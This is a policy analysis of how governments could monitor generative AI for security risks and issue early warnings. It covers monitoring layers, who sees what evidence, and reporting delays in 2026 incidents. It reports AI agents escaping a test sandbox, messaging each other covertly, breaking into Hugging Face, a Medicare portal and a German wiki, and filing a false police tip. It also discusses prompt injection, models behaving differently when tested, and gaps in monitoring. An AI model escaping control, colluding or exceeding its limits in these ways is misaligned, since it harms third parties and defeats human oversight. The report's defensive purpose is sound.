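# Continuous monitoring and early warning of generative AI security risks by public authorities

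## What public authorities would monitor, and the steps from event to warning

Continuous monitoring of generative AI is the ongoing collection and analysis of data about AI systems while they are in use. Public authorities would use it for early warning, which means learning of a security risk soon enough to notify the people who can act on it before most of the harm has happened. Governments are poorly placed to do this because private companies hold most of the information about how these systems perform after release. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares this with social media, where platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers were largely unaware of the risks until crises occurred.

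Generative AI means models that produce text, code, images or actions in response to instructions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces today's generative AI to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that take a great deal of data and computing power to make and then serve many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. The developer is the company that trains a model and usually runs it for others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a bank that builds a customer assistant on it. Each sees only part of what happens. The developer may have the text of a conversation, while the bank knows whether money then left an account.

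An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, so that it can take a series of actions by itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that many governments support, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, people will fairly soon be able to run models without monitoring that can do whatever today's closely monitored models can.

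### The authorities

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in the European Union. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the scientific review. Under SB 53, a California law, frontier developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

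Three US federal agencies share the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards and tests models. In April 2026, for example, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advises civilian government and industry. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from four allied countries published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026).

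The UK AI Security Institute, which studies and tests advanced models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other bodies issued a policy on AI agents. China also has a general four-phase framework for emergencies. Zhang and Kodama (2025) argue in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that the framework's prevention and monitoring phases already match the core of frontier developers' own safety policies.

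The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Four kinds of security risk

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) counts both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents. Grouping these incidents by who does what to whom helps with early warning, because the first evidence of different kinds of incident appears in different places.

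One kind is misuse, where a person uses a working model for harm such as hacking or fraud. The World Internet Conference reports that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and gain access to accounts, information or money. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that underground markets now sell ready-made AI attack tools, which allow less skilled criminals to carry out attacks. The developer may see such misuse in its logs, but if the criminal runs an open-weight model, the victim is probably the first to notice.

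Prompt injection is the standard example of an attack that targets a model or its users. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text follows the instruction as if its user had given it. Developers have made this harder, but according to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

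Model theft means copying a model's weights without permission, for example after breaking into the developer's network. The thief can then run a closed model as if it were open-weight, with no developer logging or blocking requests. Evidence of the theft would come from the developer's ordinary network security monitoring, and the model itself may behave normally.

In the remaining kind of event, no attacker is involved, but an agent acts outside its instructions. In July 2025, for example, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes. In another case, discussed by Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's agents breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA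 and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise limits its operator set to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. The definition includes incidents that harm no one outside the company.

Under that definition, an action must be "uninstructed" to count as primarily a control incident. If an agent sends money to a stranger because of a prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker, and therefore not as primarily a control incident. If the agent sends the money without any such prompting, they treat it as a control incident. An authority that knows only that the money has gone cannot tell whether to warn about an attacker's method or about the agent itself.

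### How monitoring differs from tests, audits and incident reports

A pre-release test examines a model before customers get it, and a periodic audit checks a company's systems and records at set dates. An incident report follows a particular event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, describes incident reporting as formal notification to a designated authority, and contrasts it with information sharing, which is ongoing and runs in several directions. Continuous monitoring is also ongoing, and can detect a pattern that no single company has yet recognised as an incident.

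*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, applies "monitoring" to any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. For security purposes, that is a little late to start. An authority that watched only released products would have missed an incident described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), in which a model under test at Anthropic filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The US agencies' definition of a control incident rightly covers development and evaluation too.

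Even extensive testing before release can miss dangerous failures, partly because tests cover far fewer conversations than real use. As Rao and colleagues note, a model can respond differently to the same input, and real users supply far more variety than any test. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in a million conversations. Ten thousand test conversations would have about a 1% chance of producing it even once, whereas a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

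Models may also behave differently when tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work on an observer effect, in which systems change their behaviour after recognising an evaluation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models in experiments have performed worse in evaluations than in other settings. Good scores can mislead even without this effect. The same review cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use, across more than 300,000 interactions.

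Agents make the mismatch worse, because the software around a model affects how safe it is. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that testing a model without the software that turns it into an agent gives a misleading measure of its safety as a deployed agent. Models differed by an order of magnitude in how vulnerable they were to this effect, so an authority cannot apply a standard correction to the test score.

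Better tests will narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which testers take the openings of real past conversations, stripped of identifying details, have the new model write the next reply, and audit the result. Testers then don't have to imagine every failure in advance. The method works least well where a model uses tools, because a faithful replay may require rebuilding the state of outside systems that have since changed. It also needs records of earlier use, so it is better seen as a product of monitoring than as a replacement for it.

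### From event to warning

Suppose 1,024 firms use the same customer-service agent, and a criminal group discovers a hidden instruction that makes the agent give out account details. The event is the first successful use of that instruction against one firm. The record is whatever the agent's logs keep of the conversation. These logs are part of the system's telemetry, the data it produces automatically about its own use. If nobody kept the log, there may be no evidence to find later.

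An event is detected when someone able to report it recognises it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this in layers: fast automated filters screen inputs and outputs, slower programs re-examine what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that both missed. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms. Automation misses many incidents. In one study of generative AI cloud services cited in the paper, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

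Then the developer tells the authority (notification). The authority compares the event with other reports to work out whether it is isolated or part of something larger (analysis), and sends a notice to the firms at risk (warning). The warning protects no one until the firms block the instruction or switch the agent off (action).

The two most important delays are detection lag, the time from the event until someone able to report it discovers it, and notification lag, the time from that discovery until the authority is told. In the hypothetical case, suppose the number of affected firms starts at one and doubles every four days.

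| Step | Day | Firms hit by then |
|---|---|---|
| Event: the first firm loses data | 0 | 1 |
| Detection: the developer recognises the attack | 20 | 32 |
| Notification: the developer tells the authority | 30 | 181 |
| Warning: the authority finishes its analysis and alerts all firms | 33 | 304 |
| Action: the firms block the instruction | 35 | 431 |

The attack reaches half the firms on day 36 and all of them on day 40. The warning therefore counts as early, by a single day. The condition it has to meet is

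detection lag + notification lag + time to analyse and warn + time to act < time in which the harm spreads

which here reads 20 + 10 + 3 + 2 = 35 days, against 36. Had the developer needed another week to detect the attack, the firms would have acted on day 42, with no one left to protect. Had it told the authority within one day instead of ten, they would have acted on day 26, when the attack had hit about 91 firms instead of 431.

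A day saved at any step brings the warning a day closer, but a legal deadline usually shortens only one step. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. This would have saved nine days in the invented case. It would not shorten the time before discovery, which can be much longer. For example, when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, by Hoefer's account.

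The table simplifies real cases. Nobody knows in advance how fast harm will spread, and some harm is complete at once. Deleting a database takes moments, so no warning could have saved that company's data. A warning could only help other customers of the same agent, and it would have to reach them before the failure happened again.

### Leading and lagging signs

Money lost and data stolen are lagging signs of a risk because they appear after it has done damage. Leading signs appear earlier and include a rise in attempted attacks and near misses, which are events that caused no incident but foreseeably could have. If a filter had stopped the same hidden instruction 15 days before the first theft, and the developer had reported that near miss, the authority could have begun work before any firm lost anything. Hoefer argues that close calls can also reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas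 an accident reveals what failed once.

Lagging signs record actual harm, but counts of them are a poor measure of risk. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, these counts reflect the number of systems in use, reporting delays and press attention as well as the true rate of harm. The paper tested whether a public incident database alone could be used to infer which phase of a six-phase cycle a risk was in. It used self-driving cars, for which California requires companies to report, and compared the results with the mandatory data. Agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although experts reading the same data noticed shifts that the statistical analysis had not detected.

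Most leading signs turn out to be false alarms. Attempted attacks may double because attackers have found a promising method, because the product has twice as many users, or because the developer has installed a better filter that detects attempts it used to miss. To tell these causes apart, an authority needs the number of attempts per million uses and the dates on which the filters changed, which normally only the company has.

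According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already occurred, and California's definition covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if death or bodily injury results. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries formally collect them as part of detection.

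## Who records the first signs of trouble

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer usually has the earliest record, because every request passes through its servers. Its staff may not have noticed the misuse, though, because a large service handles far more conversations than they could read, and developers use software to review almost all of them.

### The developer's layers

The fast filters that screen inputs and outputs are mostly classifiers, small models that score how likely a piece of text is to be, say, a request for malware. They have to finish in a fraction of a second, so their scores are crude.

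At this scale, small error rates produce a lot of errors. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million daily conversations are real attacks, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent conversation in a thousand. It would raise 900 correct alerts a day and about 100,000 false ones. No security team can read that many, so developers pass the flagged conversations to a slower and more expensive model that can look at the whole exchange. If this model threw out 99% of the false alerts and kept all the real ones, staff would have about 1,900 cases a day, a little under half of them real. The 100 attacks the classifier missed would never reach the slower model. Periodic analysis of stored logs might still find them, but by then days or weeks may have passed.

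The filters keep changing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and expanded its use of probes, which check a model's internal activity, rather than the text, for signs of dangerous behaviour.

Developers' public promises vary a lot. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 frontier developers. Six explicitly describe monitoring outputs, and the other five mention it without operational detail. Seven describe monitoring users. The survey covers only published frameworks, which may not match practice. Anthropic's framework, for example, doesn't mention user monitoring, yet the company publishes long reports about users it has caught.

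Developers also have to watch the agents they test and use themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which reviews what an agent has already done, from measures that block an action, such as running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Only blocking can prevent the harm, but a later review can still produce a warning for others.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to review. According to Johnson, the US agencies caution against relying on AI alone for this. That seems sensible, since a monitor built on a similar model may share the blind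 spots of the agent it watches. Monitoring can also be incomplete. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by outside reviewers that OpenAI had not been monitoring part of its internal agent traffic.

Developers often keep a conversation longer if a filter flagged it, so the conversations that filters missed, which a later investigation most needs, are likely to be deleted first. Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy was to delete API logs after 30 days, while Anthropic kept conversations that it had flagged as violations for up to two years. Some customers have "zero retention" agreements, under which the developer normally stores no conversations.

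### Summaries of use

Searching logs for patterns raises a privacy problem, because people tell AI models about their health, their families and their employers' plans. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that summarises what people use its Claude models for without staff having to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details.
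2. The system turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together, and sorts them into groups.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information.
5. Staff see a map of the groups, which they can colour by size, growth or the scores that safety classifiers gave them.

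In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, which is cheap enough to repeat every day.

The main advantage for security is that an analyst doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. A single request for a web article looks innocent, but Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and banned them. It also used Clio to watch for unexpected uses around product launches and major world events, and to find topics on which its classifiers flagged too much or too little.

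However, Clio's privacy protections make it a poor detector of rare events. Clio discards groups with too few conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 as an example of the minimum. In the invented attack on 1,024 firms, the number of victims doubled every four days. If each firm accounted for one conversation, that minimum would hide the attack until about day 23. If Clio analyzed only a 1% sample of conversations, the attack would never reach the minimum. Anthropic's published results also leave out business and API customers, whose agents may have access to money or company data.

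Clio also cannot formally guarantee privacy, because its summaries are free text. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the summaries when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations, but an authority that received regular summaries from developers would still have to treat them as sensitive data.

Since 2025 Anthropic has also used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of public reports on how people use Claude for work. The reports are informative about ordinary use but wouldn't help an authority much with attacks.

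### Published reports on malicious use

Developers' own misuse reports give outsiders the best view of what the companies find in their logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and espionage. In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude in planning and operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, went from first access to bulk data theft at a software company within hours.

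Not every case starts with an automatic alert. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public information as sources, alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. An investigation may also grow well beyond its starting point. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a supposed expert community in Israel whose website was full of copied academic work.

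A developer often sees only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user had not come back with the reports, OpenAI might have known only about the refused request.

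Paperwork was also the main evidence in a Russian case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October. The operators ran a front think tank in Latin America and used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, had more direct evidence. One group of accounts, probably in China, had used the company's models to produce comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.

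These reports are useful for learning attackers' methods, but they're a poor basis for estimating how much misuse there is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. A romance scam from Cambodia may have defrauded hundreds of people a month, but OpenAI's main evidence for its scale was what the scammers had typed, which OpenAI could not verify. The reports also come late, since Anthropic's September report includes activity the company had stopped as early as December. Both companies say they share information with authorities, so governments may hear of some cases sooner.

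### Deployers

A deployer can see what an agent's actions led to. If the deployer is a bank, it also knows who the customer is and which tools its assistant used. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls and queries to any document store the model searches. Security software that monitors only machines and networks won't capture most of this. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger may be using its own valid login over a normal connection, so only the content of the message would show that something is wrong.

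The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to build them to record events automatically. Deployers must monitor how the systems work and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they will usually not cover ordinary customer-service or coding agents, although these may have access to equally sensitive databases.

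A deployer can't see whether other firms have the same problem, or whether the developer has just changed a filter. It may also struggle to explain what it does see. According to workshop slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026), an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on where and how it runs, and the causes of that behaviour are hard to determine from the outside. Sidhu and colleagues write that when several agents work together, their memory systems may not keep enough information to trace an incident. A bank that notices one strange transfer would probably attribute it to a bug or a customer's mistake.

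### Cloud and compute providers

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon, which may then hold the logs instead of the developer. The cloud company's automatic monitors mostly measure whether the service is running. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour.

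The 38.3% figure for incidents that people reported comes from their study. The researchers used records from Microsoft's internal incident database for June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents with the same number from other cloud services. Engineers and customers had reported only 13.7% of the incidents in the other services. Generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% against 3.8%, and its incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control.

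Part of the gap probably comes from immaturity, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones for different products. A more basic problem is that when a model promptly gives a wrong or harmful answer, every measure of the service's health looks normal, so a person has to notice the error.

The study is mainly about reliability, so it does not show that automation misses 38% of security incidents. Of the generative AI incidents, 49.8% were degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and only 14.5% were invalid outputs. All the data come from one company, and they end before agents were in wide use. The study also counts only incidents that were detected. Automation could well miss a larger share of attacks, because attackers try to stay hidden.

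A company that only rents out chips sees even less of the content. It knows who is paying, how many chips they use and how much data moves, but usually not what the customer's model is doing. One criminal in Anthropic's September report ran part of an operation on ten rented Amazon servers, which probably looked much like any other customer's. Payment records can help investigators identify someone afterwards but are unlikely to give much early warning.

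### Victims, security firms and independent researchers

Victims often discover the harm first, without knowing that AI was involved. One scam in OpenAI's February report used fake law firms to target people who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI could see the scammers translating messages and making fake bar association membership cards. The FBI, which collects victims' reports through its Internet Crime Complaint Center, had issued a public alert about the scam in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI may have known about the scam well before publishing the report, but the case shows that complaints can lead to a public warning without any data from the developer.

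Some harms are so spread out that neither the developer nor the deployer can detect them, and Sidhu and colleagues note that finding these depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Six of the 11 developers' frameworks explicitly describe channels for reporting problems. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies training or testing agents also set up such channels for affected third parties, who may not be customers. Authorities need no legal powers to use public databases such as the OECD's incident monitor, which scans news media, and the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. However, these databases contain only what the press reports or people choose to submit.

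Security firms can compare many victims at once. In July 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported on a method of stealing data from hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi and described how the malware reached the victims. Anthropic described the same operation in September as part of its case on Russian espionage, and added how the group used AI and which other organisations it was targeting.

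Independent researchers rarely have access to logs, but they can find flaws before attackers use them. Eight of the 11 frameworks explicitly mention bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. But one attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted.

### Why no one sees the whole chain

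When attackers use a stolen API key, for example, each party involved has a different part of the evidence. An API key works like a password, letting whoever has it send requests to the model on the owner's account. According to Anthropic, attackers linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

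| Party | What it can see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The attacker's requests, on the key owner's account | Who is really sending them |
| Owner of the key | A higher bill and unusual usage | What the requests were for |
| Target | Strange logins and data leaving its network | That a model was involved, and which one |
| Cloud company | Traffic from a paying customer's servers | The purpose of the traffic |

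If the developer's filters catch the attack and staff contact the account holder, they reach another victim.

The target usually can't tell which company's model an agent runs on. The agent's requests come from a user's computer or a rented server, so the address in the target's logs doesn't identify the model's developer. The software that turns a model into an agent can often run models from several companies, and OpenAI reports that attackers may use different ones at different stages of an operation. An agent can identify itself when it visits a website, but its operator can switch this off or supply a false name. Even the person paying for access may be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic describes criminals who sold cheap access to Claude and secretly sent their customers' requests to a different model.

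Only two of the 11 developers, Microsoft and NVIDIA, mention a way of tracing their models' outputs or applications downstream. NVIDIA's framework describes watermarks, hidden patterns that the model puts into what it generates. These can help identify an image or a long text, but a login attempt or a short web form leaves little room for a pattern.

A developer can often settle the question by searching its logs for the target's address at the time of the attack. But the target has to guess which developers to ask, and ask before they delete the logs. If the agent ran on a downloaded open-weight model, there may be no developer's log to search. It is also unclear who should combine the evidence. In November 2026, NIST still listed evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

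## How long the incidents of 2026 took to reach governments

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of AI agents acting outside their instructions, because OpenAI, which developed the agents, and Hugging Face both published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and some escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them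 joined the attack.

### A calendar of signals

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the agents and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
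| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and resumes tests on 7 July | OpenAI's security leaders, who do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice, having told law enforcement | The public, though nobody knows whose agents they were |
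| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same incident | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI discloses the missed signals of May and June in detail | The public |

OpenAI's staff were the first to notice the agents' messages and internet use, in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The team that saw them apparently did not treat them as an incident, and the people who ran the response in July did not understand how much the messages mattered. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, on-call staff correctly worked out that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and move around the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

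So the monitoring tools did pick up some of this behaviour, and the failure was mainly in judging what it meant. The unauthorised internet access in May seems to meet the US agencies' definition of a control incident, since nobody had instructed it and it broke a limit that OpenAI had set. If so, OpenAI had an incident to report about eight weeks before it told anyone outside the company.

It is still unclear why nobody escalated the early signs. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but writes "should have" in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the signs. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why they were not escalated, because their work mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation. The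 account of May and June therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so state prosecutors may learn more.

### How the victim and the developer found out

Hugging Face was much faster, although it also missed signals at first. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian consultancy, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. The attack was busiest on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by Monday 13 July, about two and a half days after they first got data from its servers. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes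 on any day of the week.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The total delay was five days at most, which is very short compared with the other cases here. But the report described an unknown attacker using an unknown model. The FBI could have warned other companies about the method, but it had no way of knowing that it should alert OpenAI, the one company that could stop the agents at their source.

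The two companies made the connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. After Hugging Face's notice appeared, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network started a separate investigation, which found login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

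Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Each company had part of the answer for several days. An authority that held both OpenAI's incident record of 5 July and Hugging Face's report might have matched them sooner, but only if both contained details such as server names.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) described its first statement as preliminary findings and named Hugging Face as a partner in the investigation, but did not mention notifying any public authority. The European Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but it concerns a different case, in which agents took over a German wiki. EU reporting duties may not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the model that carried out most of it was never on the market.

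### What OpenAI changed

The main change is to how OpenAI monitors its models' "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It already used software to check this text in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires such checks whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or testing.

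OpenAI's monitors are meant to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

The new rule would probably have made a real difference. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, starting at about 14:43, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets. If staff had classed the alert as severe, the pause would have come by about 13:00 under the new rule. On 27 June the rule might have changed the decision itself, because staff had established that the alert was real, which would now be a reason to pause.

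OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI tuned the monitors in its later review to recognise the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. The next incident may involve different behaviour, or occur in agent traffic that OpenAI does not monitor.

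All of these deadlines apply inside the company. OpenAI's new response plan includes deciding who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no time limit for telling a government.

### The Medicare portal

In Australia, one incident affected the same government body that needed to be warned about it. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

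Documents that the government released in November show how long detection and reporting took. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

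The first figure could easily have been larger. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of billions of old training and test runs, which it began because of the July Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all. Services Australia evidently had not noticed anything on its own servers.

The warning was then delayed further inside the government. OpenAI had sent it to an address where members of the public report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They opened it on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, began testing whether the flaw was real on the Monday, and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, adds that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber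 intelligence agency, the same day, but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, about three months after the breach.

Those nine days are short compared with the 83 before them. OpenAI might have shortened them by telephoning, but a government can fix this part of the delay without a developer's cooperation. If an AI company's report of a break-in goes to the same inbox as amateur bug reports, the people who open it may not know how urgent it is.

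### False tips, visa forms and other cases

The Philadelphia case was less serious, but the delay was similar. Anthropic took about two months to discover that its model had submitted a false tip. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that the tip had been marked as spam. The police therefore had the evidence from the start, but they had no reason to think that an AI model had sent it. As in the Medicare case, the public body learned what had happened only because the developer searched its own records.

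The same is likely true of the 20 incomplete visa applications that another model filed with the US State Department while Anthropic was testing it. A half-finished form looks like one the applicant abandoned. One such form does little harm, but an agent that can file 20 could presumably file 20,000, and an agency would want to be told before that happened.

The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini models had entered the systems of three private companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Google confirmed that this happened during testing.

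TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents occupied a disused German wiki for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. OpenAI had not noticed the activity when independent researchers found it. The company confirmed the case on 5 September, although Reuters had established that its leaders had known for weeks. The Commission will not say when it received OpenAI's incident report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the story became public.

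In the table, detection lag is the time from the event until the party named in the second column found it. The Hugging Face attack appears twice because the victim and the developer discovered it separately.

| Case | Who found it | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (victim) | Hugging Face | About 2 days | Up to about 3 days, to law enforcement |
| Hugging Face attack (developer) | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days | 1 day, by public statement |
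| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | Anthropic | About 2 months | Up to about 2 weeks |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Probably months | Undisclosed |
| Visa forms | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini and three companies | Not established | Not established | Not established |

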